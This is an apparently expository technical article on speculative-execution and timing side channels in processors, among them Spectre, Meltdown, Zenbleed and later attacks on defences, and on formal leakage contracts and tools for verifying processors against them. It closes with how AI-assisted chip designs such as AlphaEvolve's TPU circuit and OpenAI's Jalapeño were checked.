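The simplest form of Spectre gets around a safety check. Suppose a program holds a list of 16 values and checks that a requested position is within the list before it reads anything. Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018), in *Spectre Attacks*, describe an attack on such a program that goes roughly like this:

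1. The attacker requests valid positions until the predictor expects the check to succeed.
2. The attacker requests a position far beyond the end of the list, where a secret byte is stored, at a moment when the list's length is not in the cache.
3. While the processor waits for the length, it guesses that the check will succeed. It reads the secret byte and uses it to choose an entry in a second table, which brings one line of that table into the cache.
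4. The length arrives, the check fails, and the processor discards the results. The line stays in the cache, and its position gives away the byte.

A byte has 256 possible values, so the attacker times 256 blocks of memory, one for each value. Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *Meltdown* with the value 84. When they timed the blocks afterwards, only block 84 was fast to access.

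Another form, Spectre v2, targets indirect branches, which jump to an address that the program calculates or reads from memory. The attacker trains the predictor so that the victim briefly jumps to a piece of its own code that leaks data.

Kocher and colleagues also wrote a JavaScript program that read memory from the browser running it. Google's engineers looked for a defence inside the browser's JavaScript engine, but *Spectre is here to stay* (Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues, 2019) reports that they knew of no software defence that covers every case. Chrome therefore now relies on running untrusted code in separate processes.

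Meltdown reads kernel memory without needing a wrong guess about a branch. Operating systems used to map the memory of the kernel, their privileged core, into every program's address space and mark it as off limits. Trying to read it caused an exception, but on affected processors the forbidden value could reach later instructions before the exception took effect, and those instructions left a trace in the cache. Lipp and colleagues read kernel memory this way at up to 503 kilobytes per second. KAISER, a change to operating systems that removes most kernel memory from the address space of ordinary programs, largely prevents Meltdown but does not stop Spectre.

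### Why these processors could pass a functional proof

A functional proof against the ISA would have missed both attacks, because an ISA specifies the results of instructions but not their timing, and these processors produced the right results. Nobody had such a proof, however. Arm's checks in 2016, for example, were bounded and left out the memory system.

Mcilroy and colleagues put the argument in mathematical form. The architectural state consists of the registers and memory that software can see. The microarchitectural state also includes caches and predictors, so many microarchitectural states correspond to the same architectural one. A processor is correct if, for every sequence of steps the architecture prescribes, it can get from a microarchitectural state that matches the starting architectural state to one that matches the final architectural state.

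A program can receive a secret bit, load a certain line into the cache only if the bit is 1, and then erase the bit from registers and memory. It ends in the same architectural state either way, so both runs count as correct, but whether the line is in the cache still reveals the bit. A more detailed model of the processor would not change this result, because the reference does not distinguish between the two final states.

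Timing can become part of a program's results, because most processors let programs copy a clock reading into a register. But the ISA only requires the clock to keep advancing, so a memory read conforms whether it takes 40 ticks or 300. RISC-V's optional Zkt extension requires certain arithmetic instructions to take the same time for all operands, but it does not require a memory read to take the same time whether or not the data is in the cache.

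The premise about results holds for Spectre. Meltdown is harder to judge, because an ISA does guarantee that ordinary programs cannot access kernel memory, yet programs using the attack could obtain its contents. Whether the processors broke this guarantee depends on what "access" means. If it means that a load completes and delivers a value to a register, there was no access, because the processor discarded the load and raised the exception. Lipp and colleagues take this view and see no security problem at the architectural level. If "access" includes any influence of kernel memory on what the program can observe, the processors broke the guarantee. A functional proof would normally check the first meaning, although software developers relied on the second.

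Engineers could have written a stricter rule that a load without permission must never pass its value to another instruction. A formal tool could in principle have found violations of this rule in the processors that Meltdown affects. The rule would not have exposed Spectre, because the victim program has permission to read the secret and only the program's own check should have prevented the read.

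Walter, Athanasiou and Manolios (2025), in *Global Microprocessor Correctness in the Presence of Transient Execution*, argue that functional correctness can cover these flaws. They propose adding an imaginary instruction to the reference ISA that reports whether an address is in the cache. The instruction may return yes or no for addresses the program is allowed to access, so designers can build any cache they like, but it must return no for all other addresses. A processor vulnerable to Meltdown fails this test because the discarded load can bring a forbidden address into the cache.

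Spectre needed a more complicated definition, since the program may use all the addresses involved. Walter and colleagues tried both definitions on small processor models, using tests instead of full proofs. Their work shows that a better reference could expose the flaws. It does not contradict the argument about the ISAs that companies publish, since they also describe a processor open to Meltdown as conforming to its ISA.

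Kocher and colleagues concluded that ISAs need to state what information a processor may leak. Such specifications are now called leakage contracts.

### Secrecy compares two runs

Part of the difficulty is that secrecy is a different kind of property from those that engineers usually prove. An ordinary property, such as "the counter never shows 7", applies to one run at a time. If P is the set of acceptable runs and T is the set of runs that a design can produce, the design has the property if every run in T is also in P:

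> T ⊆ P

Secrecy can't be expressed as a rule that checks each run on its own. For example, three devices could each hold one secret bit and output one bit. The first always outputs 0, the second always outputs 1, and the third outputs its secret. The first two reveal nothing, so a secrecy rule must accept both. To do that, it has to allow either output whatever the secret is. It then allows every possible run, including all the runs of the third device, which reveals its secret.

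Detecting a Spectre-class leak requires comparing two runs. The usual requirement is noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer defined for systems whose users have different security clearances. The actions of users with a high clearance must not affect what users with a low clearance observe. For a processor, this means two runs that differ only in the secret must look the same to the attacker.

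Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, gave such requirements a general form. A hyperproperty is a set H of acceptable sets of runs, and a design satisfies it if its complete set of runs is one of them:

> T ∈ H

One of their examples is observational determinism. If *t* and *t′* are any two runs of the design, it requires:

> If t and t′ start in states that look the same to the observer, they look the same throughout.

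Access control, by contrast, is an ordinary property, because each operation in a run either is within the user's access rights or isn't. The stricter rule about loads could therefore expose Meltdown with a single run.

If a specification guarantees an ordinary property and allows everything the design can do, the design has that property too, but this may not hold for a hyperproperty such as secrecy. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit. Both 0 and 1 are always possible, so the set of possible outputs does not depend on the secret. But a device that always outputs the secret is a valid implementation of this system. An ISA that leaves timing open creates the same problem, because it also allows timing that depends on a secret.

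### A correct multiplier that reveals its operand

A simple multiplier shows the difference between the two kinds of property. It multiplies two 8-bit numbers, *a* and *b*, and normally takes eight ticks. If either number is 0, it returns 0 after one tick. When the result is ready, it sets the signal *done* to 1.

The functional property is that the output equals *a* × *b* whenever *done* is 1. The multiplier satisfies it for all 65,536 pairs of operands. The multiplier is also equivalent to one that always takes eight ticks, as long as the check compares their outputs only when each circuit is done.

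Suppose *a* is secret, *b* is public, and the product stays in memory that the attacker can't read. The attacker sees only when *done* becomes 1:

| Secret *a* | Public *b* | Product | Ticks until *done* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0, correct | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 15, correct | 8 |

Neither run breaks a rule, since the multiplier may take one tick or eight. But the runs differ only in the secret, and the attacker can tell them apart, so the multiplier violates noninterference. A formal tool can find this pair by taking two copies of the circuit with the same *b* and searching for values of *a* that make them finish at different times. Testing only *b* = 0 would miss the leak, because the multiplier then always takes one tick.

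How much the attacker learns depends on how the program uses the multiplier. If *a* is equally likely to be any 8-bit number, one measurement reveals about 0.04 bits of information on average, because *a* is rarely 0. If the program multiplies by the bits of an encryption key one at a time, each measurement reveals one full bit, and 128 measurements reveal a 128-bit key. Making the multiplier always take eight ticks removes the leak but loses some speed.

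A proof of secrecy also depends on what the attacker can see under the definition used. The version of observational determinism that Clarkson and Schneider quote ignores repeated states, so it treats waits of one tick and eight ticks as the same. The multiplier would pass that version. It fails only if the definition counts ticks, and even then the definition would miss a leak through power consumption.

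Timing leaks can combine with speculation. Kocher and colleagues suggest, but did not build, a variant of Spectre in which a transient multiplication with secret operands keeps the multiplier busy and delays a later, legitimate one. This variant needs no trace in the cache. They conclude that a processor would still be vulnerable even if it kept speculative reads out of the cache until it had confirmed its guess.

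### Functional bugs that also leak

Some processor flaws expose secrets because an instruction does something wrong. Reports often group them with Spectre, but a functional proof could in principle have caught them.

Zenbleed, which the Google researcher Tavis Ormandy disclosed in July 2023, affects AMD's Zen 2 processors. These processors have wide registers for working on several numbers at once, and one instruction sets the upper halves of these registers to zero. To save time, the processor only marks an upper half as zero and releases the storage behind it for other uses. If the processor ran the instruction because of a wrong guess about which path the program would take, it removes the mark. By then, the storage may contain data from another program, which appears in the register.

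Zenbleed, like Spectre, involves speculation, but in Zenbleed the rollback fails. The register contains a value that the program never put there, which violates the ISA, and a single run is enough to show the error. A register check like the one in riscv-formal could have caught the bug on Zen 2 if it had covered the wide registers and recovery from mispredictions, and had searched far enough to reach the rare sequence that triggers the bug.

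GhostWrite, from 2024, is a hardware bug that does not involve speculation. Researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany found that a faulty vector instruction on two RISC-V processors, T-Head's XuanTie C910 and C920, writes directly to physical memory. It bypasses the address translation that keeps programs apart, so an ordinary program can take over the whole machine. The researchers found the bug by running the same instructions on several RISC-V processors and comparing the results. An attempt to prove that every store respects address translation would have failed because of this bug.

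| Flaw | Results in registers and memory | Runs needed to show the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Spectre | Correct | Two |
| Meltdown | Correct, if a discarded load is not an access | Two, or one with a stricter rule about loads |
| Zenbleed | Wrong | One |
| GhostWrite | Wrong | One |

A processor can have both functional bugs and side channels. SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) reports that researchers from CISPA and KU Leuven demonstrated all the major variants of Spectre on the C910, the C920 and SiFive's P550. On the C910 they read kernel memory at 338 bytes per second. A functional proof that exposed GhostWrite would not have revealed this leak. The researchers also found that software defences for other architectures do not transfer directly to RISC-V.

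### Attacks on the defences in 2025 and 2026

Most of the recent disclosures concern Spectre v2. The main hardware defence against it is isolation, which is supposed to stop a program from influencing the predictions the processor uses in the kernel. Two attacks from 2025 defeated this isolation in different ways.

Rüegge, Wikner and Razavi found in *Branch Privilege Injection* that isolation did not work reliably on any recent Intel processor. The predictor records which privilege level a prediction belongs to, but it processes its updates with a delay. If the processor switches from a program to the kernel before an update finishes, the predictor can record the program's prediction as belonging to the kernel. This breaks the rule that training by a program must never produce a kernel prediction. The rule applies to single runs, and engineers could in principle have checked it formally,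 even though it concerns the microarchitecture and not the results of instructions.

*Training Solo*, a paper from the VUSec group in Amsterdam, describes attacks that work even if isolation is perfect. The attacker gets the kernel to run some of its own branches, which train the predictor for another kernel branch. No prediction crosses between privilege levels, so a proof of isolation would have succeeded even though the attack leaks secrets. Intel responded with microcode updates for related hardware faults and a new instruction that stops earlier branch history from affecting later predictions.

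Other defences clean the predictor just before the processor uses it. On AMD processors, these defences have changed several times. Linux first replaced indirect jumps with return instructions, which normally use a separate predictor. The Retbleed attack showed that returns were vulnerable too, so AMD protected them by cleaning the relevant predictor entry whenever a program entered the kernel. After another attack, Inception, got around this, AMD introduced a sequence called *saferet*, which puts a safe prediction in place immediately before every return in the kernel.

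Trujillo and Yan broke that defence in *TONTOU* in 2026. Only a few instructions run between the cleaning and the return, and designers had assumed that an attacker could not interfere there. But a program can set a timer that interrupts the kernel at almost any moment. If the interrupt falls into this gap, the attacker can use the interrupt handler to train the predictor again. On an AMD Zen 2 processor with Linux's standard defences switched on, the attack read kernel memory at 5.47 bytes per second with about 92 percent accuracy. Meltdown was about 90,000 times faster, but a password hash is short enough to read at this speed. The attack found the file with the system's password hashes in five of ten attempts.

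Trujillo and Yan also caused wrong predictions in the kernel on Intel processors, though they built a complete attack only for Zen 2. AMD planned a change to the Linux kernel, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that Linux now includes a fix dated June. But Intel did not consider a fix necessary because practical attacks depend on many factors, and Arm classified the attack as "passive leakage", which it does not actively protect against. Without a shared rule on what a processor may leak, each company can decide for itself whether this behaviour is a flaw.

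VUSec's *Branch Target Reuse* (September 2026) described an attack on just-in-time compilers, which turn programs into machine code while they run. These compilers often replace old code with new code in the same place. Processors run the new code correctly, as the ISA requires, but they may keep branch predictions from the old code. An attacker can use these predictions to make the processor jump speculatively into the middle of the new code. OpenNET's *BTR* (2026) reports a leak of 8 bytes per second on an Intel computer with a default installation of Ubuntu Linux, enough to obtain the administrator's password hash in three to five minutes. A functional check of code replacement would pass on such a processor, because the old predictions never change the final result.

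## Proving that a processor leaks no more than allowed

A leakage contract supplies the rule that ISAs lack by listing what a running program may reveal through timing, such as the memory addresses it uses. Nothing else may affect the timing an attacker can observe. Programmers can use the list to see where they must not use secrets, and chip designers can check the hardware against it.

### The contract as a formula

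In *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts*, Reineke (2026) uses two observers to define what it means for a processor to satisfy a contract. The contract's observer follows the program one instruction at a time, as described by the ISA, and records only what the contract lists as allowed to leak. The attacker watches the real processor at every clock tick and may see, for example, when each instruction finishes.

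Let *s* and *s′* be two starting states with different data in registers and memory, but with the caches, predictors and other internal machinery in the same condition. If C(s) is the contract observer's record of the run from *s*, and A(s) is the attacker's, the processor has to satisfy:

> If C(s) = C(s′), then A(s) = A(s′).

If two runs look alike to the contract's observer, they must also look alike to the attacker. If the runs differ in something the contract allows to leak, the processor may take a different amount of time for each.

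Reineke's example is a divider that takes 32 ticks, or a single tick if the divisor is 0 or 1. Several contracts are possible:

| What a division may reveal | Does the divider satisfy it? | Effect on software |
|---|---|---|
| The number to be divided | No, since divisors 0 and 42 take different times | None, because the promise is false |
| Both operands | Yes | No division of or by a secret |
| The divisor | Yes | No division by a secret |
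| Whether the divisor is 0 or 1 | Yes | Division by a secret is safe if it is never 0 or 1 |

A contract is sound for a processor if it covers everything the processor leaks, and precise if it covers little else. The last contract in the table is the most precise of the three sound ones because it treats the divisors 7 and 8 alike, as the hardware does.

### What the constant-time contract asks of software

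The best-known contract, called constant-time, comes from cryptography. It allows a program to reveal which way its branches go, which addresses it reads and writes, and the operands of instructions whose duration varies. The values it loads, stores and adds must stay hidden. Programmers must therefore keep secrets out of branch conditions, addresses and variable-time instructions.

Suppose a program has to select *x* if a secret bit is 1 and *y* if it is 0. An ordinary "if" would reveal the bit through the branch. The formula y + bit · (x − y) has no branch, but a multiplier that finishes early for 0 would reveal the bit too. A safe version first turns the bit into a mask *m* of all 1s or all 0s and then computes:

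> y ⊕ (m AND (x ⊕ y))

If *m* is all 1s, the two *y*s cancel and *x* remains. If *m* is all 0s, the result is *y*. The program executes the same instructions in both cases.

If a program's contract record does not depend on its secrets, and the processor satisfies the contract, then the attacker's observations do not depend on the secrets either. Software developers and hardware designers can therefore work separately.

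The contract also determines whether the program or the processor is at fault for Spectre. When the victim program executes as the ISA specifies, it never reads the secret, so the contract's record contains nothing about the secret. The processor's timing reveals the secret anyway, so the processor, not the program, has violated the contract.

No contract can make every program safe. Reineke's example is a program that waits one second or 100 seconds depending on a secret, which leaks the secret on any reasonable processor.

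Chipmakers offer parts of such a contract. Arm's DIT and Intel's DOIT are modes in which certain instructions take the same time whatever data they process, and RISC-V's Zkt provides a similar guarantee without a mode to switch on. Reineke points out that these guarantees do not rule out timing differences caused by speculation, and considers how to state them precisely as leakage contracts an open research question.

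### Comparing two copies of a processor

Unique Program Execution Checking (UPEC) is an early method for finding such leaks in RTL. *Processor Hardware Security Vulnerabilities and their Detection by Unique Program Execution Checking* (Fadiheh, Stoffel and colleagues, 2018) models two copies of a processor that differ only in one secret, stored in memory that the running program has no right to read. A solver searches for a program that makes the copies behave differently. The design leaks if the secret changes the value or timing of a register that software can see, while the tool raises a warning if the secret affects only an internal register.

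Fadiheh and colleagues tested RocketChip, an open-source RISC-V design that executes instructions in order. When the secret was only in main memory, the tool proved in 35 minutes that the secret reached no internal register. When the cache also held a copy, the secret could reach 23 registers, and the team needed ten person-days to show that it spread no further.

The UPEC researchers then changed 17 of the design's roughly 250,000 lines of code to bypass a buffer in the cache. The processor became faster and still passed every test in the RISC-V framework, but the change introduced a leak they named Orc. If a forbidden read returns a secret and the next instruction uses it as an address, the processor stalls when that address shares a cache line with an unfinished write. An attacker can try up to 256 lines and time each attempt. UPEC found the leak in three minutes. It also found an ordinary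 bug in the original design, which allowed privileged software to move the start of a memory region that should have been locked.

Wang, Mohr and colleagues introduced LeaVe in *Specification and Verification of Side-channel Security for Open-source Processors via Leakage Contracts* (2023). LeaVe searches for the necessary invariants automatically. It starts with many guesses, such as "this register has the same value in both copies", and deletes those that a clock tick can break. If the remaining guesses are strong enough, LeaVe uses them to prove that the processor satisfies the contract. According to Reineke, LeaVe has verified the small cores DarkRISCV, Sodor-2 and Ibex.

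Out-of-order processors are harder to verify because their internal registers can differ in many harmless ways. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *RTL Verification for Secure Speculation Using Contract Shadow Logic*, ran LeaVe on a toy out-of-order core with four types of instruction. After 2.1 hours, LeaVe had deleted every guess and could not determine whether the core was secure.

Their own method, Contract Shadow Logic, reduces the size of the problem. A direct check of the formula needs four machines: two copies of the real processor for A, and two simple ones that follow the ISA for C. Tan and colleagues remove the simple pair and reconstruct the contract's record from the instructions that the real processors complete. They do this in two phases:

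1. Run both processors until the attacker could see a difference.
2. Let the instructions already in progress finish, and pause whichever processor is ahead so that the tool compares matching instructions. If the contract's records still agree, the difference is a leak.

The second phase is necessary because an instruction can affect timing before it finishes. Without this phase, the tool might report a leak that the contract permits.

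The direct method could not prove any of the secure designs within seven days. With Contract Shadow Logic, most proofs took no more than a few hours. Tan and colleagues added five defences to the toy core and checked each against the constant-time and sandboxing contracts. Under the sandboxing contract, anything a program loads into a register may leak, so software must never load a secret.

| Defence | Sandboxing contract | Constant-time contract |
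|---|---|---|
| Delay every load until it is certain to count | Proof, 21 minutes | Proof, 10 minutes |
| Delay only loads that follow a branch | Proof, 151 minutes | Proof, 37 minutes |
| Load early, but withhold the data from later instructions | Proof, 66 minutes | Leak, 0.4 seconds |
| The same, only for loads that follow a branch | Proof, 45 hours | Leak, 0.1 seconds |
| After a branch, delay only loads that miss the cache | Leak, 6.5 minutes | Leak, 5.9 minutes |

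The third and fourth defences satisfy one contract and violate the other. They protect data that the processor loads speculatively, which is enough if a program never loads secrets on purpose. But a constant-time program may already have an encryption key in a register, and an instruction that the processor later discards can use that key as an address.

Tan and colleagues also applied the method to BOOM, a larger open-source out-of-order core. The extra code took about eight hours to write. After two hours, the tool found a three-instruction program that violates the sandboxing contract. The program loads a secret from a misaligned address, which raises an exception, but the next instruction uses the value before the exception takes effect. A 2020 version of UPEC missed this leak because its users had to name the source of speculation in advance and had named only branches. After excluding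 misaligned addresses, Tan and colleagues found two more leaks, one through illegal memory accesses and one through branches. When they excluded those too, the search ended after 24 hours without an answer.

The method cannot yet prove a repaired BOOM secure. Proof time grows exponentially with the size of the reorder buffer, which holds the instructions in progress. The toy core's buffer normally had four entries, while realistic ones have more than 100.

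LeaVe and Contract Shadow Logic also assume that the processor computes the right results. Reineke explains that this is legitimate because, if a processor implements its ISA correctly, the instructions it completes produce the same contract record as the ISA does. But correctness still needs a separate proof, and Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala write in *Granite* (2026) that they know of no work that has joined the correctness and leakage proofs into one theorem.

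### Finding a contract for an existing processor

These methods need a contract to start with, and writing one by hand requires detailed knowledge of the processor. Wang, Mohr and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of Sound and Precise Leakage Contracts for Open-Source RISC-V Processors*, present a tool, LeaSyn, that writes it automatically. The user supplies a template of possible clauses, such as "a division reveals its divisor". LeaSyn then proceeds as follows:

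1. Simulate many pairs of short programs and note which pairs differ in timing.
2. Choose the clauses that separate all of these pairs and as few others as possible.
3. Search for a leak that the chosen clauses miss, up to a limited number of ticks. If there is one, add it to the pairs and return to step 2.
4. Try to prove with LeaVe that the contract holds for runs of any length.

For the divider, the tool might first choose a contract that reveals only which instruction runs. The search in step 3 then finds that dividing by 0 and dividing by 5 take different times, so the tool adds the clause about the divisor. It can reach the more precise contract only if the template contains clauses such as "the divisor is 0" and "the divisor is 1".

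LeaSyn produced proven contracts for six open-source RISC-V processors, each in less than 48 hours. Such a contract describes what a processor leaks, whether or not that leakage is acceptable. If the hardware leaks every operand, a contract that lists every operand is sound, but no program can then use a secret without leaking it.

Outsiders cannot use these tools on commercial processors because they do not have the RTL, but they can test the finished chips. The tool Revizor generates random programs with pairs of inputs that look alike under a contract, runs them on an Intel or AMD processor and measures whether an attacker could tell the inputs apart. Reineke reports that it can rediscover Spectre and several related attacks without being programmed to look for them, and that a later version found previously unknown leaks in processors from both companies. A similar tool, Scam-V, led to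 the discovery of a vulnerability in Arm's Cortex-A53.

*Automated Template-free Synthesis of Instruction-Centric Leakage Contracts for Black-Box CPUs* (Moreno Sánchez, Patrignani and colleagues, 2026) presents Malcos, a tool that turns such test results into contracts without needing the RTL or a template. In one example, a processor saves space by storing all registers with the value 0 in the same place. Tests show that an attacker can distinguish copying a 0 from copying a 1, but not copying a 1 from copying a 2. Malcos combines the two results into a clause under which an instruction reveals whether it writes a 0 to a register.

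On real x86 and Arm processors, Malcos learned clauses for well-known leaks, such as those through the data cache. Its contracts cover every leak that appeared during testing, but they have not been proven to cover all other leaks.

Testing is also useful when the RTL is available but too large for a proof. In *Coverage-Guided Pre-Silicon Fuzzing of Open-Source Processors based on Leakage Contracts*, Geier, Hajipour and Reineke (2025) simulate two copies of a core with different data and favour test programs that make the copies' internal states diverge in new ways. Favouring such programs helped them find contract violations in BOOM faster.

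### How a permitted choice can hide a leak

In Granite, Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala use the proof assistant Rocq, rather than a model checker, to prove that a processor both computes correctly and satisfies its leakage contract. They also handle choices that an ISA leaves open, which most earlier work on leakage avoided.

For example, an ISA may let a processor finish a few more instructions before responding when a device interrupts it. Suppose a processor responds at once if a secret bit is 1 and one instruction later if it is 0. An ordinary correctness proof shows that the specification permits every run of the processor. The specification permits both responses, so the proof succeeds even though the timing of the response reveals the bit. Clarkson and Schneider's system that may output 0, 1 or a secret has the same weakness.

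The order of two phrases makes the difference. An ordinary proof requires:

> For every secret, there are permitted choices that explain the processor's run.

The choices may change with the secret. Granite instead requires:

> There is one rule for making the choices, based only on public information, that explains the processor's run for every secret.

The processor in the example fails this test. A rule that doesn't know the secret bit can't tell when the processor will respond.

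Lau and colleagues call this rule the driver. It decides when the specification moves on to the next instruction and when it takes an interrupt. A second component, the witness, may depend on secrets, but it supplies only values that the receiver has to ignore, such as the signals on a data wire while another wire marks them as invalid. Finally, there has to be a function *f* that calculates everything the attacker observes from public information:

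> attacker's record = f(public inputs, contract's record)

If two runs have the same public inputs and the same contract record, *f* gives the same result for both, so the attacker cannot distinguish them. The proof does not require a particular *f*, so designers may choose any timing that depends only on public information.

To show that a driver and *f* exist, Lau and colleagues use a shadow copy of the circuit that contains no secrets. Their simplest example is a multiplier that finishes early if an operand is 0, and the contract permits it to reveal whether one is. For each multiplication, the shadow copy receives only that information. If an operand is 0, the copy multiplies 0 by 0, and otherwise it multiplies two numbers whose bits are all 1. The proof shows that the original and the copy always finish at the same tick. If the multiplier also finished early for small numbers, the proof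 would fail, because the contract's record is the same for 3 × 5 as for two large numbers.

### A proof for a whole processor

The processor in the main proof has a four-stage pipeline with branch prediction, exceptions and interrupts, and it communicates with outside devices. Its shadow copy runs the same program with dummy data in memory. Whenever an instruction reaches the execute stage, the copy replaces its own branch decision, address or information about zero operands with the value from the contract's record. The proof shows that the two processors stay synchronized.

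This proof would fail for a processor with a Spectre-style leak. The contract's record omits instructions that the processor later discards, so the copy would lack the address that a discarded load had used. This reasoning covers every leak that changes the observed timing, including undiscovered ones.

The processor fetches and decodes instructions along the predicted path, but it avoids the problem by executing each instruction only after all earlier ones have finished. It therefore never reads data speculatively, whereas fast commercial processors do so all the time.

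Lau and colleagues found a mistake in the contract when they could not complete the proof. The first version listed branch conditions, addresses and whether a multiplication had a zero operand. On an interrupt, however, the processor jumps to an address that software has stored in a special register, so anything written to that register affects which instructions run next and therefore their timing. They had to add writes to this register, and to the one that enables interrupts, to the list. An earlier proof about constant-time software for RISC-V did not catch this problem because it did not include the hardware.

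Lau and colleagues then joined the processor proof to a program for Salsa20, an encryption method. They compiled an existing C version with standard tools and analysed the resulting machine code. The analysis labels each register and byte of memory as public or secret and rejects the program if a secret reaches a branch, an address or a variable-time instruction. It accepted Salsa20 in less than a second. Because they had proved the analysis correct, they obtained a single theorem that the processor's public output signals change at the same ticks whatever the key and the message are.

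The theorem does not depend on the compiler, since the analysis examined the compiler's output. It also does not depend on the contract being right, because the contract connects the hardware proof to the software proof, and a mistake in it would have made one of them fail. The theorem concerns secrecy and does not show that the program encrypts correctly. The analysis also cannot handle programs that respond to interrupts, although the processor can run them.

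The parts that still have to be trusted include Rocq's core, the memory model, and a 200-line program that translates the design into SystemVerilog. The memory model assumes that response time may depend on the addresses of requests but not on the data, and nobody has proved that a real cache system behaves this way. Lau and colleagues synthesized the design for an FPGA but have not tested it in a complete system.

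### The limits in 2026

Granite's processor supports only a small subset of RISC-V instructions. It runs one hardware thread, so two programs never share its execution units at the same time, and its programs cannot modify their own code. The method relies on a single clock, and Lau and colleagues do not yet see how to extend it to several. They expect the difficulty of adding instructions and threads to lie mainly in functional correctness.

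No published proof covers a large commercial out-of-order processor. Reineke writes that current verification methods do not scale to complex commercial cores, and suspects that this is true even for the companies that own the designs. BOOM is the largest core with partial results. Tan and colleagues credit UPEC with a partial proof for a version of BOOM that delays loads until earlier branches are settled. Another tool, VeloCT, can show which of BOOM's instructions are safe to use with secrets. However, Reineke notes that its contracts rule out branches and memory accesses even on public data, and hardly any useful program can avoid using them.

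Reineke suggests that designers could instead build processors that satisfy a contract by construction. Granite's cautious pipeline is a small step in this direction. It is unclear how much speed a large processor built this way would lose.

### The choice of observer

A contract closes the gap that Spectre exploited if the attacker in its definition can see what a real attacker sees. Engineers don't have to list attacks in advance. BOOM's leaks through misaligned addresses were found this way.

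The list of permitted leaks is a new source of mistakes, but proofs can catch many of them. The hardware proof fails if the list is too short, as happened with Granite's interrupt registers, and safe programs fail the software check if it is too long. The list therefore does not appear in the combined Salsa20 theorem.

The theorem includes a definition of the attacker, which no proof can check. Granite's attacker sees in which tick signals on the processor's outside connections change. Lau and colleagues also prove that secrets do not affect the timing and addresses of memory requests, which would protect against someone who examines a shared cache. But the model excludes an attacker who measures power consumption or how signals change within a tick. A multiplier that always takes eight ticks can satisfy the contract and still use more power for some operands than for others.

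Engineers can assume a stronger attacker, such as one who measures the processor's power consumption. Reineke describes work on "power contracts" in which researchers verified that the small Ibex core leaks no more through its power consumption than a contract allows. They had to write the link between the circuit and the contract by hand. Assuming a stronger attacker makes the proof harder and forbids more optimisations, so a company has to decide which attacks matter for its product. A smart card that a thief can hold needs protection against power measurements more than a server in a locked building does.

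## AI-designed chips and how they have been checked

People use "AI-designed" for chips designed in very different ways. A model may have rewritten one circuit in an existing design, helped a team of engineers with parts of a project, or turned a short written request into a finished layout on its own. The available checks also differ, because engineers can compare a rewritten circuit with the old version but have nothing equivalent for a processor built from a one-page request.

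### Rewriting a circuit in an existing design

In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had improved a circuit for the TPU, Google's AI chip. AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose changes to a program and automatic tests to select the best ones. It rewrote the Verilog of an already optimised arithmetic circuit and removed some unnecessary bits. Google's TPU designers confirmed that the circuit still worked correctly, though DeepMind did not say how they checked it. DeepMind added that the synthesis tools had independently found the same improvement.

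Some changes of this kind are easy to check. The sum of two 8-bit numbers is at most 510, which fits in nine bits, so an equivalence check will still pass if a tenth bit is removed. If a bit is unnecessary only because one of the inputs stays below some limit, the proof has to assume that limit.

OpenAI described larger changes in November 2026, including some to AMD's chips. Its models rewrote the SystemVerilog of important blocks in AMD's flagship graphics processor, according to 凤凰网's *AI开始优化自己的“大脑* (2026), a Chinese news report. A combined measure of power, performance and area improved by up to 14 percent in individual blocks, so the whole processor will improve by less. AMD has put some of the changes into a design it recently sent for manufacture, but nobody has published measurements of the finished chips.

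The models used Synopsys tools to check that each change preserved the block's behaviour. *OpenAI 联手 AMD，在旗舰 GPU 中抠出 14% 物理极限* (郑, 2026) points out that OpenAI has not disclosed which kind of equivalence check this was. This matters because the models also change how many clock cycles an operation takes. In OpenAI's own chip, Jalapeño, a rewritten multiplier uses about 15 percent less area and delivers its result after one cycle instead of two. A check that pairs registers, or compares outputs cycle by cycle, would report a difference. Engineers have to compare the two results when each is ready, then check that the surrounding logic reads the new one at the right time.

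郑 gives an example of what can go wrong when a model removes a register. Suppose a block passes data to a receiver that sometimes has to pause. During a pause, the old version keeps a finished result in one register and the next piece of data in another. The new version has only one register, so the next piece of data overwrites the result unless the block tells the sender to wait. Tests in which the receiver never pauses will all pass, but a sequential equivalence check that allows pauses at any time should find the lost data within a few clock cycles.

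Rearranging additions can also change a result. A circuit can add up 16 products one after another or in a tree of four layers, which is faster. For whole numbers the sum is the same, provided that the adders are wide enough. Single-precision floating-point numbers have only 24 significant bits, so the order can matter:

> (16,777,216 + 1) + 1 = 16,777,216
>
> 16,777,216 + (1 + 1) = 16,777,218

In the first line, rounding discards each 1. An equivalence check would reject the rearranged circuit, and engineers would have to decide whether the difference is acceptable. The difference is often acceptable for an AI chip, but the check then needs a reference that specifies the allowed error.

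### OpenAI's Jalapeño

In June, OpenAI (2026) and Broadcom unveiled Jalapeño, a chip for running language models in data centres. Human teams developed it with AI assistance, and Broadcom handled the silicon implementation. OpenAI said its models had accelerated parts of the design and optimisation.

OpenAI says the chip took nine months from initial design to tape-out. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, count about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out in November 2025. Much of the gap comes from the different starting points, since OpenAI's figure puts the start of design in February 2025. But Shan and colleagues also write that design work began in the middle of 2024, which is consistent with OpenAI's figure only if the early work doesn't count as design. Either schedule is fast, but neither shows how much of the speed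 came from AI, because OpenAI also had an experienced partner and spent heavily.

凤凰网 reports that OpenAI estimates that changes proposed by its models reduced the standard-cell area, the space taken up by logic gates, by about 13 percent in the vector unit and 10 percent in the matrix unit. In August, Shan and colleagues had reported 8 and 10 percent, but the two sets of figures may measure different things.

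OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) credits AI with shortening "design, measurement, and verification loops" but doesn't name the checks the design passed before tape-out. Broadcom probably ran the usual ones, since complex chips are its business. Outsiders can't tell which arithmetic units, if any, have a formal proof.

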